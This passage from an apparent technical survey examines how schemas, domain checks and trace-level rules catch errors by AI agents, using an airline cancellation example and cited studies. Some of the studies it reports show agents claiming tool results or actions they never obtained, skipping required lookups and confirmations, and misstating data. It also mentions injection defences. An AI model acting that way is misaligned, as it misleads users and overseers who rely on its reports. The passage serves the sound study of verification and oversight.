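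|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

Jacob and colleagues used only one injected text for each agent, so the zeros are weak evidence by themselves. The stronger reason to expect security is that the permitted types cannot hold an instruction. They also counted only attempts to change what the agent does, such as making it create an extra file, and not attempts to mislead it with false information, which the method does not prevent.

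The protection did not measurably reduce the performance of the shopping and scheduling agents, but the bug-fixing agent solved about a third fewer problems. Bug reports often explain in words what should happen and why, and reducing a report to a category and some line numbers removes most of that explanation. Jacob and colleagues also needed considerable testing to find a suitable schema for this agent. The method seems best suited to tasks where the decision depends on a few facts that a designer can list in advance.

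### Checking commands before they run

Other checks look up facts about the system in which the agent works. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a program that examines shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system) before they run. It checks three things:

- whether the command has valid syntax, according to the shell's own parser
- whether the program that the command names is installed
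- whether each option, such as `--force`, appears in that program's help text or manual

The test set had 9,930 commands for 482 programs. Of these, 1,986 were valid, and the rest were split equally among bad syntax, nonexistent programs, invalid long options and invalid short options. The checker caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The syntax and program checks caught every syntax error and nonexistent program, with no false alarms. All 198 false alarms came from the option check, because the checker had failed to extract some real options from the help text.

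A 10% false-positive rate would be a bigger problem in normal use than in this test, where four out of five commands were invalid. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 commands and 50 are invalid. The checker would catch about 48 of them but also flag 95 of the 950 valid commands, so about two thirds of its alarms would be false. Althoubi recommends blocking a command only when it fails the syntax or program check, and warning the agent when an option looks wrong.

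Althoubi reduced the false positives to 7.0% by ignoring options with one dash and several letters, which are often ambiguous. The share of errors caught could not have fallen as a result, because the test contained no invalid options of that form.

The checker also has no information about what the user wanted, so a well-formed command that deletes the wrong folder passes all three checks. Althoubi assumes that the agent makes honest mistakes and that no one is trying to get around the checker.

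A second experiment by Althoubi shows how the format of a message affects which mistakes a check can find. It compared ways for an agent to specify an edit to a code file. When the agent gave line numbers and the file had since shifted by one line, the edit changed the wrong lines in 99.1% of cases and produced no error. When the agent quoted the code to replace and the software required an exact, unique match, a misplaced edit failed. The airline could apply the same idea by adding the passenger's surname to the cancellation call. If the agent then mistyped the booking code, the surname would usually not match the booking, and the software could stop the call.

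### Rules and a model checker for medical records

Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, tested checks on the content of medical records. Six agents worked in a simulated radiology department, where they recorded who had been told about a finding, prepared notes for cancer meetings and updated follow-up recommendations. The study used 48 invented cases, 43 of which also had a version with a misleading document. Each agent handled every version of every case under three sets of checks, making 1,638 runs. The main measure was the share of runs with at least one high-severity error, such as recording a serious finding on the wrong side of the body.

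| Checks before each action | Runs with a high-severity error |
|---|---|
| Permissions and input validation | 19.4% |
| The same, plus 11 coded rules | 16.7% |
| The same, plus the rules and a language model as checker | 13.2% |

Even the most basic setting checked permissions and input format, much as a schema would, yet almost one run in five passed these checks and still had a serious error. The coded rules checked, for example, whether a cited report existed, was current and belonged to the right examination. The model checker then compared each proposed entry with the source documents, looking for unsupported certainty, contradictions and relevant omissions.

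The rules and the model checker each reduced serious errors by about three percentage points, averaged over all six agents. The evidence for the rules is weaker because the 95% confidence interval for their effect includes zero, running from a reduction of 6.1 points to an increase of 0.5. The interval for adding the model checker runs from a reduction of 6.3 points to a reduction of 0.7. The effect was too small to establish for any single agent.

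In one case, a scan had revealed a blood clot in a patient's lung, but there was no record that anyone had told the doctor responsible. An older report on a different examination mentioned a phone call about another finding. The agent listed that call in its summary of the new scan, which suggested that someone had already passed on the new results. A rule blocked the entry because the call came from a report on another examination. The agent then removed the claim and asked for someone to report the clot in person.

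Most blocks were mistakes, however. With both layers on, only 191 of 595 blocked actions would have caused an error. The mistaken blocks did not measurably reduce the share of tasks completed, because the agents could revise a blocked action and try again. In a hospital, each unnecessary block would require another model call or take up a person's time. A serious error still occurred in 41 of the 170 runs where the checks correctly stopped an action, sometimes because the agent removed only the claim that had triggered the rule and resubmitted the rest.

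Even with every check on, 17.4% of the runs that contained a misleading document ended in a serious error. In one case, a letter from another hospital placed a collapsed lung on the left, while the department's own report placed it on the right. An agent that copies "left" from the letter can cite a real, current document about the correct patient, so rules about sources would not reject the entry. Eminovic and colleagues tried a larger model as the checker on two agents, and it did not help. This suggests that the remaining errors were hard to spot because the documents appeared to support them.

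## Why a valid output can still be wrong

Finding an error in a valid message often takes facts from outside it. Suppose the airline's agent sends this call:

```json
{ "reservation_id": "K7QM2X", "reason": "illness", "refund_usd": 180 }
```

The call is valid. Whether it is right depends on the answers to some further questions:

| Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does booking `K7QM2X` exist? | A lookup in the reservation system |
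| Does it belong to this customer? | A lookup, plus the customer's login |
| Is the refund due 180 dollars? | A lookup, plus the fare rules |
| Did the customer say she was ill? | Reading the conversation |
| Did she want to cancel this flight? | Reading the conversation, or asking her |

The first three questions each have one correct answer in the airline's records. A *domain check*, code that compares a message with an organisation's records and rules, can answer them. The last two require judgement about what the customer meant. "Please get me off the Tuesday flight" could be a request to cancel or to move to Wednesday. If she has two bookings, both booking codes would pass every lookup, but she wants to cancel only one of the flights.

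### Restaurant orders

*When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) measures how often valid messages are wrong, using a benchmark called OrderBench. Each of its 300 cases is one customer's request to a restaurant with a seven-item menu. The model turns the request into a JSON order with the status `accepted`, `needs_clarification` or `rejected_safety`, and a program compares the order with a correct answer that Li coded by hand. The cases are divided equally among ten categories, such as simple orders, items not on the menu, and allergy conflicts.

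Four open models handled every case in two modes, for a total of 2,400 calls. In prompt-only mode, the model received the schema as text. In schema mode, the provider also enforced it. Li's two main measures are:

- *Semantic success*, which requires the right status and an exact match on items, quantities, changes, allergies and dietary needs.
- *Unsafe acceptance*, which means accepting an order that conflicts with an allergy or diet, or that includes something the restaurant does not offer.

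| Model | Mode | Valid against schema | Semantic success | Unsafe acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | Prompt only | 100% | 83.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Schema | 100% | 81.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B | Prompt only | 100% | 31.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | Schema | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompt only | 68.7% | 31.7% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Schema | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
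| Gemma 2 2B | Prompt only | 91.7% | 0% | 45.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Schema | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

Even the best model, whose output was always valid, got more than one order in six wrong. Gemma's overall unsafe acceptance rate of 41.7% understates the problem, because all of its unsafe acceptances occurred in five of the ten categories, where it unsafely accepted 125 of 150 cases.

Semantic success requires every detail to be correct, so an order that leaves out a default size counts as a failure, although the kitchen would probably make the right dish. In schema mode, Qwen chose the right status in 78% of cases, but only 30.7% of its outputs were correct in every detail.

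Some of these errors are much easier to catch than others. One customer wrote, "I'm allergic to peanuts. Get me satay noodles." Gemma should have rejected the order, but accepted it in schema mode. The benchmark's menu lists the allergens in each item, so a program could compare them with the customer's allergies and block the order. This works only if the program has the right allergies, and 4.7% of all outputs in schema mode recorded allergens incorrectly. A restaurant could ask about allergies in a separate form instead of relying on the model to record them.

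Another customer asked for "Two vegan bowls, only one with avocado." In schema mode, Qwen ordered avocado in both. With simplified field names, its order was:

```json
{ "status": "accepted",
  "items": [ { "item": "vegan bowl", "quantity": 2, "add": ["avocado"] } ] }
```

The correct order was:

```json
{ "status": "accepted",
  "items": [ { "item": "vegan bowl", "quantity": 1, "add": ["avocado"] },
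             { "item": "vegan bowl", "quantity": 1, "add": [] } ] }
```

The restaurant sells both orders, so checking the menu can't show which one is right. The only evidence that Qwen's version is wrong is in the customer's sentence.

Li also argues that a schema cannot stop a model from adding pineapple to a burger when the restaurant does not offer it. A schema could prevent this by listing each item's permitted extras in an `enum`, but token masking might then lead the model to add cheese instead of asking the customer.

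Schema mode reduced unsafe acceptances by 5.0 percentage points for Llama (p = 0.001) and 3.3 points for Gemma (p = 0.013). Li ran eight such comparisons, and only Llama's result would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. Schema mode significantly changed semantic success only for Gemma, raising it from 0% to 2.0%.

### Copying facts from documents

Models also make mistakes when the input contains the correct values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting data from 5,000 text records, 209 records from PDF images and 115 from meeting recordings. The models received the images and recordings as text transcripts, so the results do not depend on how well they process pictures or sound. The main measure, *value accuracy*, is the share of values that exactly match the correct answer.

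| Source | Most accurate model | Value accuracy | Outputs valid against the schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | GLM-4.7 | 83.0% | 97.2% |
| Images | Gemma 4 31B | 67.2% | 99.5% |
| Audio | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.7% | 86.0% |

In one meeting, participants discussed a product for people aged 15 to 35, but a model gave the range as "25 to 35". The schema accepts any string in that field, and the range is plausible, so only a comparison with the transcript would reveal the error.

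The 23.7% for audio probably overstates the problem. Exact matching marks "United States" wrong when the expected answer is "American", and a list with the right items in the wrong order can score zero. When Singh and colleagues gave partial credit for matching words, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 46.4% on the same recordings. They also counted every value in an invalid output as wrong and turned off the models' reasoning where they could.

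Singh and colleagues work for a company whose model, Interfaze-Beta, ranked sixth overall. This is a reason to be more cautious about the ranking than about the gap between validity and accuracy, which was roughly 15 to 25 points across the 21 models.

Shapiro and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared Python implementations using GPT-4o mini. Of 1,194 valid outputs from invoices and complaints, 642 scored below 0.99 out of 1 for quality, compared with 9 of 737 valid summaries. The scoring was automatic, and no one had yet confirmed that each low score reflected a real error.

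The Structured Output Benchmark includes GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not the models that came after them. Some newer models do well on other extraction tasks:

- *FormBharo* (2026) tested a voice agent that fills in forms for people in rural India. GPT-5.5 extracted 99.79% of answers correctly from accurate transcripts. With transcripts from speech recognition software, the best result for any model was 98.94%.
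- *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) tested models on papers about how a muscle protein binds calcium. GPT-5.5 reported 95.7% of the expected information correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 90.6%.

The tasks were different, so these results do not show how far newer models have closed the gap on the earlier benchmarks. The study of scientific papers also ran each of its seven models five times. Across all seven, 19.2% of values were correct in some runs and wrong in others, while 4.4% were wrong every time. Running a model twice and comparing the answers could expose many of the inconsistent errors but might miss those that occur in every run.

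### Whether enforcement changes the answer

A schema fixes the form of the values, but it might also make the values themselves better or worse. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 open models and GPT-4o on 995 emails, such as requests for sick leave or equipment loans, and compared five ways of asking for JSON. The two that did best both put the schema and an example in the prompt, and in one of them the software running the model also enforced the schema.

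| Result across all models | Prompt only | Prompt and enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Failed outputs | 1,597 | 18 |
| Completely correct outputs | 7,791 | 7,646 |
| Missing fields or values | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| Wrong values or extra fields | 14,171 | 20,652 |

The first two rows are counts of whole outputs, and the last two are counts of individual faults. Enforcement prevented almost all failures, but slightly fewer outputs were completely correct.

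Part of the increase in wrong values may come from how errors are counted. An output that fails entirely has no values to mark as wrong, and enforcement turned many such outputs into complete ones with errors. But this cannot explain the whole increase, because one DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters failed only once without enforcement, yet its number of completely correct outputs fell from 433 to 364 when enforcement was added.

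Chavan (2026) found the opposite effect in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*. The study tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Constrained decoding made every output valid, and with the XGrammar tool it raised the content accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 77.1% to 98.6%. Some of the improvement across the models came from simple formatting fixes, such as writing a price as the number 4.98 instead of the string `"4.98"`.

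One task required a web search and an email, but the smallest Qwen model only ever called the search tool. The output was still valid because the schema required at least one call. Requiring two calls would have exposed the error but also forced a second call on any request that needed only one. The small Llama model made both calls and received full marks, although the body of its email was just "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

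In another test of small models, constrained decoding made the results much worse. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, gave a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters 200 requests to schedule meetings. All its calls were valid with and without constrained decoding, but the share with the right content fell from 91.5% without it to 48.0% with it. In one case, the model entered 180 minutes for a requested 30-minute meeting. A wrong duration was the only fault in 102 of the 104 incorrect calls made with constrained decoding, which suggests a specific problem with that field, not a general loss of ability.

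Chavan's and Ray's results may differ because several of Chavan's models often got the form wrong, so enforcement could help them, while Ray's model already wrote valid calls. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an intermediate result in which enforcement changed accuracy by 0.0 percentage points for Llama and Mistral models whose function calls were already valid.

If a model already produces valid output almost every time, a developer could skip constrained decoding and use a validator to reject the rare invalid message. This avoids the risk that masking will change the values. Both approaches are worth testing on the actual task, because Ray's and Chavan's results come from models much smaller than the ones most companies use through OpenAI or Anthropic.

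### Valid JSON with missing sections

"Valid" can also mean only that an output is well-formed JSON, which is a weaker standard than matching a schema. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a system that turns logs from one work shift into summaries for the next crew. In the first version, a model read the whole log and wrote the whole summary. Every summary was valid JSON, but none had content in every required section. A crew member who found an empty event list could not tell whether nothing had happened or the model had left something out.

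A strict schema could have detected these faults by requiring every section and rejecting empty lists. But if nothing had happened during a shift, the model would have had to invent an event to pass the check.

Microsoft's engineers checked whether the value for each field in the schema already existed in the log. More than half of the fields had values that did, including timestamps and severity levels. Software now copies those values, and the model only makes decisions that require interpretation, such as how to classify an event. If the model returns a different value for a copied field, the software keeps the one from the log and records the discrepancy.

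This raised the share of summaries with all required content from 0% to 47%. The remaining failures all came from shifts in which the operator had recorded no system conditions. The engineers changed the software to write an entry for those shifts stating what it had examined and that it had found nothing. The share rose to 73% and then to 100%.

The test used only 15 synthetic logs, and the 100% means that every section had content, not that the model classified each event correctly. The case for copying values is stronger because a copied timestamp matches the log by design, regardless of the test. The airline could likewise remove `refund_usd` from the cancellation tool and take the amount from the booking, so the agent could not write 1,800 instead of 180.

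### Checks in public workflows

Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, studied how people protect automated actions in 6,003 public templates for n8n, a platform where users build workflows by connecting blocks on a screen. For each template, they traced whether a model's output could lead to an outside action, such as sending an email or updating a database.

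| What stands between the model and the action | Share of workflows |
|---|---|
| A condition, parser or other logic | 41.8% |
| Nothing that the study could detect | 26.5% |
| Approval by a person | 2.8% |
| No path to an outside action | 22.7% |
| Unclear | 6.2% |

Even the 41.8% is little evidence of correctness, because a block that sorts emails into two folders counts as logic whether or not it tests anything. Only 1,829 workflows had any of the platform's error handling, and Tang and colleagues could connect it to a model's output in 684, or 11% of all workflows. The most common settings made the workflow continue after an error or try again. Neither helps when a model writes the wrong amount in the right format, because the platform does not register an error.

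One workflow in the study extracts data from invoices and does much more checking than most. Its code repairs the model's JSON, looks for duplicates and compares each invoice with a database, and a person reviews ambiguous cases. But Tang and colleagues point out that these checks do not fully validate the extracted data against the original invoice. If the model read $1,800 as $180 on a new invoice, the wrong amount could be recorded undetected.

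These results describe how the workflows are designed, not how well they perform. Many public templates are examples or tutorials, and companies may add stronger checks to their private versions.

### Refusing when unsure

Li recommends checking each valid order against the menu and the safety rules, and making the software *fail closed*. This means that if a check fails or cannot reach a decision, the action does not go ahead. The agent should ask for clarification, and the software should not try to repair fields that affect safety. For the airline, such a check could look like this:

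```text
look up the booking
if the lookup fails or finds nothing:       do not cancel; ask for the code
if the booking belongs to someone else:     do not cancel; pass to a person
if refund_usd differs from the refund due:  do not cancel; pass to a person
otherwise: show the customer the flight and refund from the booking,
           and cancel only if she answers yes
```

The software can look up facts in the airline's records, but it has to ask the customer what she wants. It should show her the flight and refund from the booking, not from the agent's description, so that she sees what the airline is about to cancel, though she may still say yes without reading it.

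Failing closed also blocks some requests that are fine. Suppose a customer with a dairy allergy orders a burger without cheese. If the menu lists dairy as an allergen for the whole burger, the check will refuse a safe order. The check can accept the order only if the restaurant records which ingredient contains the dairy and updates that record whenever a recipe or supplier changes. OrderBench includes such orders, but Li used the checking program only to score the models, so the results do not show how many good orders it would block in use.

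Mistaken refusals can be common, as they were in the radiology study. Failing closed also makes the agent dependent on the systems it checks. If the airline's reservation system goes down, the agent cannot cancel any flights, and the airline needs another way to help customers whose refund deadline is about to pass.

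## Why checking each message misses skipped steps

An agent that skips the lookup sends nothing for the check to test, so even a check that fails closed can't catch the omission. A short proof shows that stricter checks do not help.

### The deletion argument

A run is a list of entries, m1 to mn, and C is any check that accepts or rejects one entry without using the others. C could be a schema, a set of coded rules or a language model that reads the entry. A run passes if C accepts every entry.

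```text
1. Suppose the run m1, m2, ..., mn passes.
2. Then C accepts each of its entries.
3. Delete any entry. The others have not changed,
   so C still accepts them.
4. So the shorter run passes too.
```

C cannot enforce "look up the booking before cancelling it", because it would have to accept the complete airline run and reject the same run without the lookup. C can reject a run only by rejecting one of its entries, and every entry in the shorter run is also in the complete one, so C would reject the complete run too. The airline could make C reject all cancellation calls, but then no customer could cancel.

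The complete airline trace has nine entries, and the argument applies to any of them:

| Entries deleted | What the run now lacks | Do the remaining entries pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | The lookup | Yes |
| 4 and 5 | The question and the customer's yes | Yes |
| 8 and 9 | The notice | Yes |
| All nine | Everything | Yes, because nothing is left to reject |

Some runs contain no tool calls. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents follow written procedures, including a cabin-safety manual for airlines. In 21% of Claude Haiku 4.5's failures on that manual, the model replied in ordinary text and never called a tool.

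For the same reason, C cannot detect steps done in the wrong order. If it accepts each entry, it accepts them in any sequence, so a run that sends the notice before cancelling the flight also passes.

Letting C consult the airline's records would not help it detect the skipped lookup either. `get_reservation` only reads the booking, so the records are the same whether or not the agent called it. A domain check that compares the refund with the amount due would stop a wrong refund, but it would not reveal that the agent had asked the customer to confirm a flight it knew nothing about. If the reservation system kept a list of lookups, C could consult that, but it would then be reading part of the trace.

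Checking each message separately works well for rules that can't be broken by removing entries from a run. One such rule is "Never refund more than 1,000 dollars". If every refund in a run is within the limit, removing entries cannot create one that exceeds it.

### A schema for the whole log

One way round the problem is to apply the schema to the log instead of to each message. Suppose the airline's software saves the tool calls as a JSON array:

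```json
[
  { "tool": "get_reservation",    "reservation_id": "K7QM2X" },
  { "tool": "cancel_reservation", "reservation_id": "K7QM2X" },
  { "tool": "send_notice",        "reservation_id": "K7QM2X" }
]
```

The JSON Schema keyword `contains` requires at least one entry in an array to match a description. This schema demands a lookup:

```json
{
  "type": "array",
  "contains": {
    "type": "object",
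    "properties": { "tool": { "const": "get_reservation" } },
    "required": ["tool"]
  }
}
```

If the lookup is missing, the log fails validation. Checking entries one at a time could not detect this omission. The airline could use `if` and `then` to require a lookup only when the log contains a cancellation.

However, `contains` ignores position, so an agent could cancel the flight, look up the booking afterwards and still pass. The keyword `prefixItems` describes each position separately, so the airline could require a lookup first, a cancellation second and a notice third. The airline would also have to set a minimum length, because `prefixItems` tests only the positions that exist and accepts an empty array. Even then, fixed positions can cause the schema to reject a run that followed the procedure. If the customer misreads her booking code and the agent has to look it up twice, every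 later call shifts by one position and the run fails.

Matching values is harder still. Here the agent looked up another passenger's booking and then cancelled this customer's:

```json
[
  { "tool": "get_reservation",    "reservation_id": "K7QM2Z" },
  { "tool": "cancel_reservation", "reservation_id": "K7QM2X" },
  { "tool": "send_notice",        "reservation_id": "K7QM2X" }
]
```

This log passes with either keyword. Standard JSON Schema can compare a booking code with a constant or pattern written in the schema, but it cannot require two entries in such a log to have the same booking code. Its only keyword for comparing entries with each other, `uniqueItems`, checks whether whole entries are identical, and a lookup is never identical to a cancellation. Ajv, a widely used validator, has a non-standard option called `$data` that lets a schema refer to a value elsewhere in the document. But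 the reference has to point to a particular place, so it has the same problem with positions.

A developer could instead generate a new schema for each run with the right booking code as a constant. Anand and colleagues do something similar in their own language for checks. One of their medical tasks requires a call to `inspect_patient` for the patient `PT-CINDER`. This works in a benchmark because the developer knows the right values before the run starts. An airline learns the booking code during the conversation, so another program would have to find it and put it in the schema, and that program might as well compare the two entries itself.

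Checks for exact values can also reject good runs. Anand and colleagues had to remove some checks by hand because the checks accepted only one spelling of an address, so "London, United Kingdom" would fail if the check specified "London, UK".

### Evidence of an earlier step

The other way round the problem is to make a later message carry evidence of the earlier step. Suppose `get_reservation` returns a reference number with each result, and the cancellation call has a required field for it:

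```json
{ "reservation_id": "K7QM2X", "reason": "change_of_plans",
  "refund_usd": 180, "lookup_id": "LK-48213" }
```

An agent that skipped the lookup has no number to enter, but it could make one up, and the schema would accept it if the form were right. A true-or-false field called `looked_up` would be an even weaker check, because the agent would only have to write `true`.

The software can detect an invented number by searching the trace for a lookup result with the same number and booking code. This check uses the rest of the run, not just a single message.

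A signed receipt avoids the search. The server uses a secret key to compute a code from the booking and the time, and the cancellation tool verifies the code with the same key. The cancellation call would still pass if someone deleted the lookup from the record, but an agent that never made the lookup could not have obtained the receipt. No tool returns the customer's yes, so the airline would need something like a confirmation button that issues its own receipt.

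Some models report results from tools that never ran. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. A run counted as fabricated if no tool returned any output but the answer claimed a result or a completed action. The fabrication rate was 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open model. These rates are lower bounds because the detection rule missed about a third of the cases that a language model flagged.

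The software around the models caused much of the problem. Among the proprietary models, 469 runs had no tool call, and in 462 of them the model had written a tool request and a final answer in the same text. The software accepted the answer and ended the run without executing the request. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with its native function-calling interface. The models are also fairly old, so the rates are a poor guide to how often current agents fabricate results.

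The study gives stronger evidence that fabrication is hard to see without the trace. Gurram wrote a validator that checks which tools ran, with what arguments, and whether the values in the answer came from their results. On the same 306 runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% with simple word matching and 5.6% with the validator. The model had called no tools in 94% of those runs.

People made similar mistakes when they had only a task description to judge by. The majority verdict of three annotators differed from the validator's on 18 of 85 runs. In eight of those, the agent used no tool but described a plausible result. When Gurram compared all 18 with what the tools should have returned, the evidence supported the validator in 16 cases and the annotators in none.

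A comparison with the trace has to be specific to be useful. Gurram also tried a monitor that withheld any answer containing a number that no tool had returned. It withheld 62 of GPT-4o-mini's answers, but without the monitor the model had got only 24% of those tasks wrong, compared with 56% of all tasks. The monitor did poorly partly because it flagged list numbering and parts of dates. A dedicated field such as `lookup_id` is easier to check because it has to match a specific recorded value.

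### How often agents skip steps

MANTRA provides the most detailed counts. Its 285 tasks come from six procedural manuals, including the airline, retail and telecom policies of τ²-bench. GPT-5.4 wrote the tasks and the checks on the trace, and separately wrote a model of what each manual permits. A *solver*, a program that searches for cases satisfying a set of logical formulas, then looked for runs of up to 16 calls where the checks and the model of the manual disagreed. The software repaired the disagreements where it could, and Anand and colleagues inspected the final tasks by hand.

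In one task, a passenger is shouting at the crew and refusing to stow his bag. The agent must classify the misconduct, notify the captain, try to calm the passenger and arrange a report. It must notify the captain before taking either of the last two steps, and it must not record a restraint or call the police.

Six models each attempted every task five times, for a total of 8,550 runs. They failed 10,895 checks, a little over a quarter of the roughly 39,000 implied by the average number of checks per task.

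| Why the check failed | Failed checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never made a required call with the right arguments | 6,349 | 58% |
| The agent made a forbidden call | 2,184 | 20% |
| The agent never made a call that an ordering rule depends on | 2,006 | 18% |
| The agent made the calls in the wrong order | 250 | 2% |
| The agent satisfied none of several permitted alternatives | 105 | 1% |

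Missing calls account for 76% of the failures, and wrong order for only 2%. The 76% is a share of failed checks, not of runs, and one skipped lookup can fail several checks. It also includes some errors that are not skips, because an agent that calls the right tool with the wrong booking code fails the same check as one that never calls it. But some forbidden calls do result from skipped steps, as when an agent orders a new laptop without checking whether one is in stock.

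Most of the calls that agents left out were lookups. In the airline tasks, `get_flight_status` alone accounted for 306 failed checks. Anand and colleagues also measured how often an agent changed something before looking up anything at all:

| Model | Airline tasks | Retail tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 36B | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 8B | 15.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 30.0% | 1.4% |
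| GPT-OSS 20B | 31.4% | 8.4% |

The retail figures understate skipped steps because they exclude any agent that made at least one lookup, even if it skipped the one that mattered. In one retail task, a customer wanted to swap an item in an order. Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 8B both looked up the order and then changed it without looking up either item, and failed all five attempts. Qwen3.6 made six lookups, found that the order could no longer be changed, and left it as it was. It passed all five attempts. Across all retail tasks, item lookups accounted for 615 failed checks.

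The models in this test were small or medium-sized, so the largest current models may skip fewer steps.

Agents can also skip work that a task implies but doesn't state. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, placed ten models in four simulated public-service offices, such as a city budget team and a hospital planning ward staffing. In 600 runs, the agents were told to write a short text file summarising the files in the directory. They produced something in 86.0% of these runs but read the office's records in only 50.0%. So in at least 36% of these runs, the agents produced something without reading the records.

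This is weaker evidence of skipped steps than MANTRA provides, because no procedure told the agents to read the records. An agent could have listed the file names, read the introductory file and considered that enough for a short summary. But only 0.2% of turns in the main experiment's 2,400 runs contained an invalid action, so a schema check would have found almost nothing wrong.

When the agents had no assigned task, the pattern reversed. They read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced something in only 18.7%. Those runs don't count as omissions, because nothing was required. The agents also had no way to ask a person what to do, and in about a third of the runs they stated that they needed an instruction.

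### Why outcome scores hide skipped steps

Many benchmarks score an agent mainly by the final state of a database. Looking up a record or getting the customer's confirmation doesn't change that state, so if the airline's agent skips both steps but happens to have the right details, the run still gets full marks. An agent can also reach a correct answer without using the prescribed tools.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked behind such scores on τ-bench. Three models attempted the airline and retail tasks four times each. GPT-5 then read every transcript alongside the policy and looked for six kinds of violation:

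- breaking the policy
- misstating the policy
- claiming an action that the agent did not take, or failing to report one that it did
- misreporting data from a tool
- ignoring or misreading what the customer wanted
- leaving a question unanswered

Under this method, called Procedure-Aware Evaluation, a run succeeds only if it reaches the right result with no violations.

| Model | Tasks | Original success rate | Success without violations | Successes with a violation |
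|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes therefore contained a violation, but only some of these violations were skipped steps. On the airline tasks, misstatements of policy or data made up 35% of GPT-5's violations, 65% of Kimi's and 55% of Mistral's. Policy breaches made up between 24% and 35%, which include both skipped checks and forbidden actions, such as cancelling a flight that was not eligible for cancellation.

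Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 successful airline runs that GPT-5 had flagged for violations and confirmed 124 of them. The review doesn't measure how many violations GPT-5 missed, including in its own runs.

In one case, Kimi skipped a confirmation. A customer moving to a cheaper flight asked Kimi to put the refund on a travel certificate, but the booking system rejected the certificate. Kimi then sent the $2,580 refund to a gift card without asking her again. The benchmark's correct answer also used the gift card, so the final state matched and the run got full marks. Kimi had also told the customer that one of her flights left at 5 pm, when the tool had returned 11 pm.

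A missing action can even improve an outcome score. In another run, GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel or change a simulated customer's flight and offered her a new booking instead. She agreed, but her message also contained the signal that ended the conversation, so GPT-5 never made the booking. The run counted as a success because the benchmark's correct outcome was an unchanged database. If GPT-5 had made the booking the customer approved, the run would have failed.

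### Long conversations

An agent might be more likely to skip a step when it read the procedure many messages ago. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) addresses this less directly than its title suggests, because its "omission constraints" are prohibitions, such as not using bullet points, headings or the word "however". Its "commission constraints" are things that every response must contain: a status label, an incident number and a closing tag. The study therefore counts a missing closing tag as a commission failure, although it is closer to an omission in the airline's sense.

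The models investigated a simulated fault in a web application for between 5 and 25 turns and then wrote a detailed report on it. Gamage tested 12 models but recorded results for each rule for only four. In the version with no extra tool descriptions added to the context, the share of reports that obeyed three of the rules changed as follows from turn 5 to turn 25:

| Model | No bullet points | Incident number | Closing tag |
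|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73% to 20% | 100% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60% to 10% | 100% to 100% | 47% to 33% |
| Nemotron 120B | 77% to 63% | 37% to 100% | 43% to 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% to 100% | 100% to 100% | 100% to 100% |

Mistral's results fit the title well, but Qwen left out the required closing tag in more than half of its reports at every length tested. The decline in obeying prohibitions also comes mainly from the ban on bullet points, which models are prone to break when asked for a detailed report. The models obeyed the bans on headings, "however" and the first person in at least 87% of reports throughout.

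All eight rules apply to each response separately, so a program could detect every violation by checking one message at a time, as Gamage did. None of the rules requires the agent to do one thing before another. A study of whether long conversations lead to skipped lookups would have to give the agent the cancellation procedure at the start, fill the conversation with other requests, and only then ask it to cancel a flight.

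## Writing required steps as rules over a trace

A program that has the whole trace can find a skipped lookup, but only after someone has written the procedure as rules that the program can test. Developers often use *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about the order of events. The airline needs three of its operators:

```text
G p      p is true at this entry and at every later one
F p      p is true at this entry or at some later one
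p W q    p is true at every entry before the first q,
         or to the end of the run if q never comes
```

If `lookup`, `cancel` and `notify` stand for calls to the airline's three tools, and `->` means "if ... then", two rules cover the lookup and the notice:

```text
response:     G (cancel -> F notify)
precedence:   (not cancel) W lookup
```

The response rule requires a notice after every cancellation, and the precedence rule requires a lookup before any cancellation. Neither rule requires a cancellation, so a run that ends when the customer answers "no" satisfies both.

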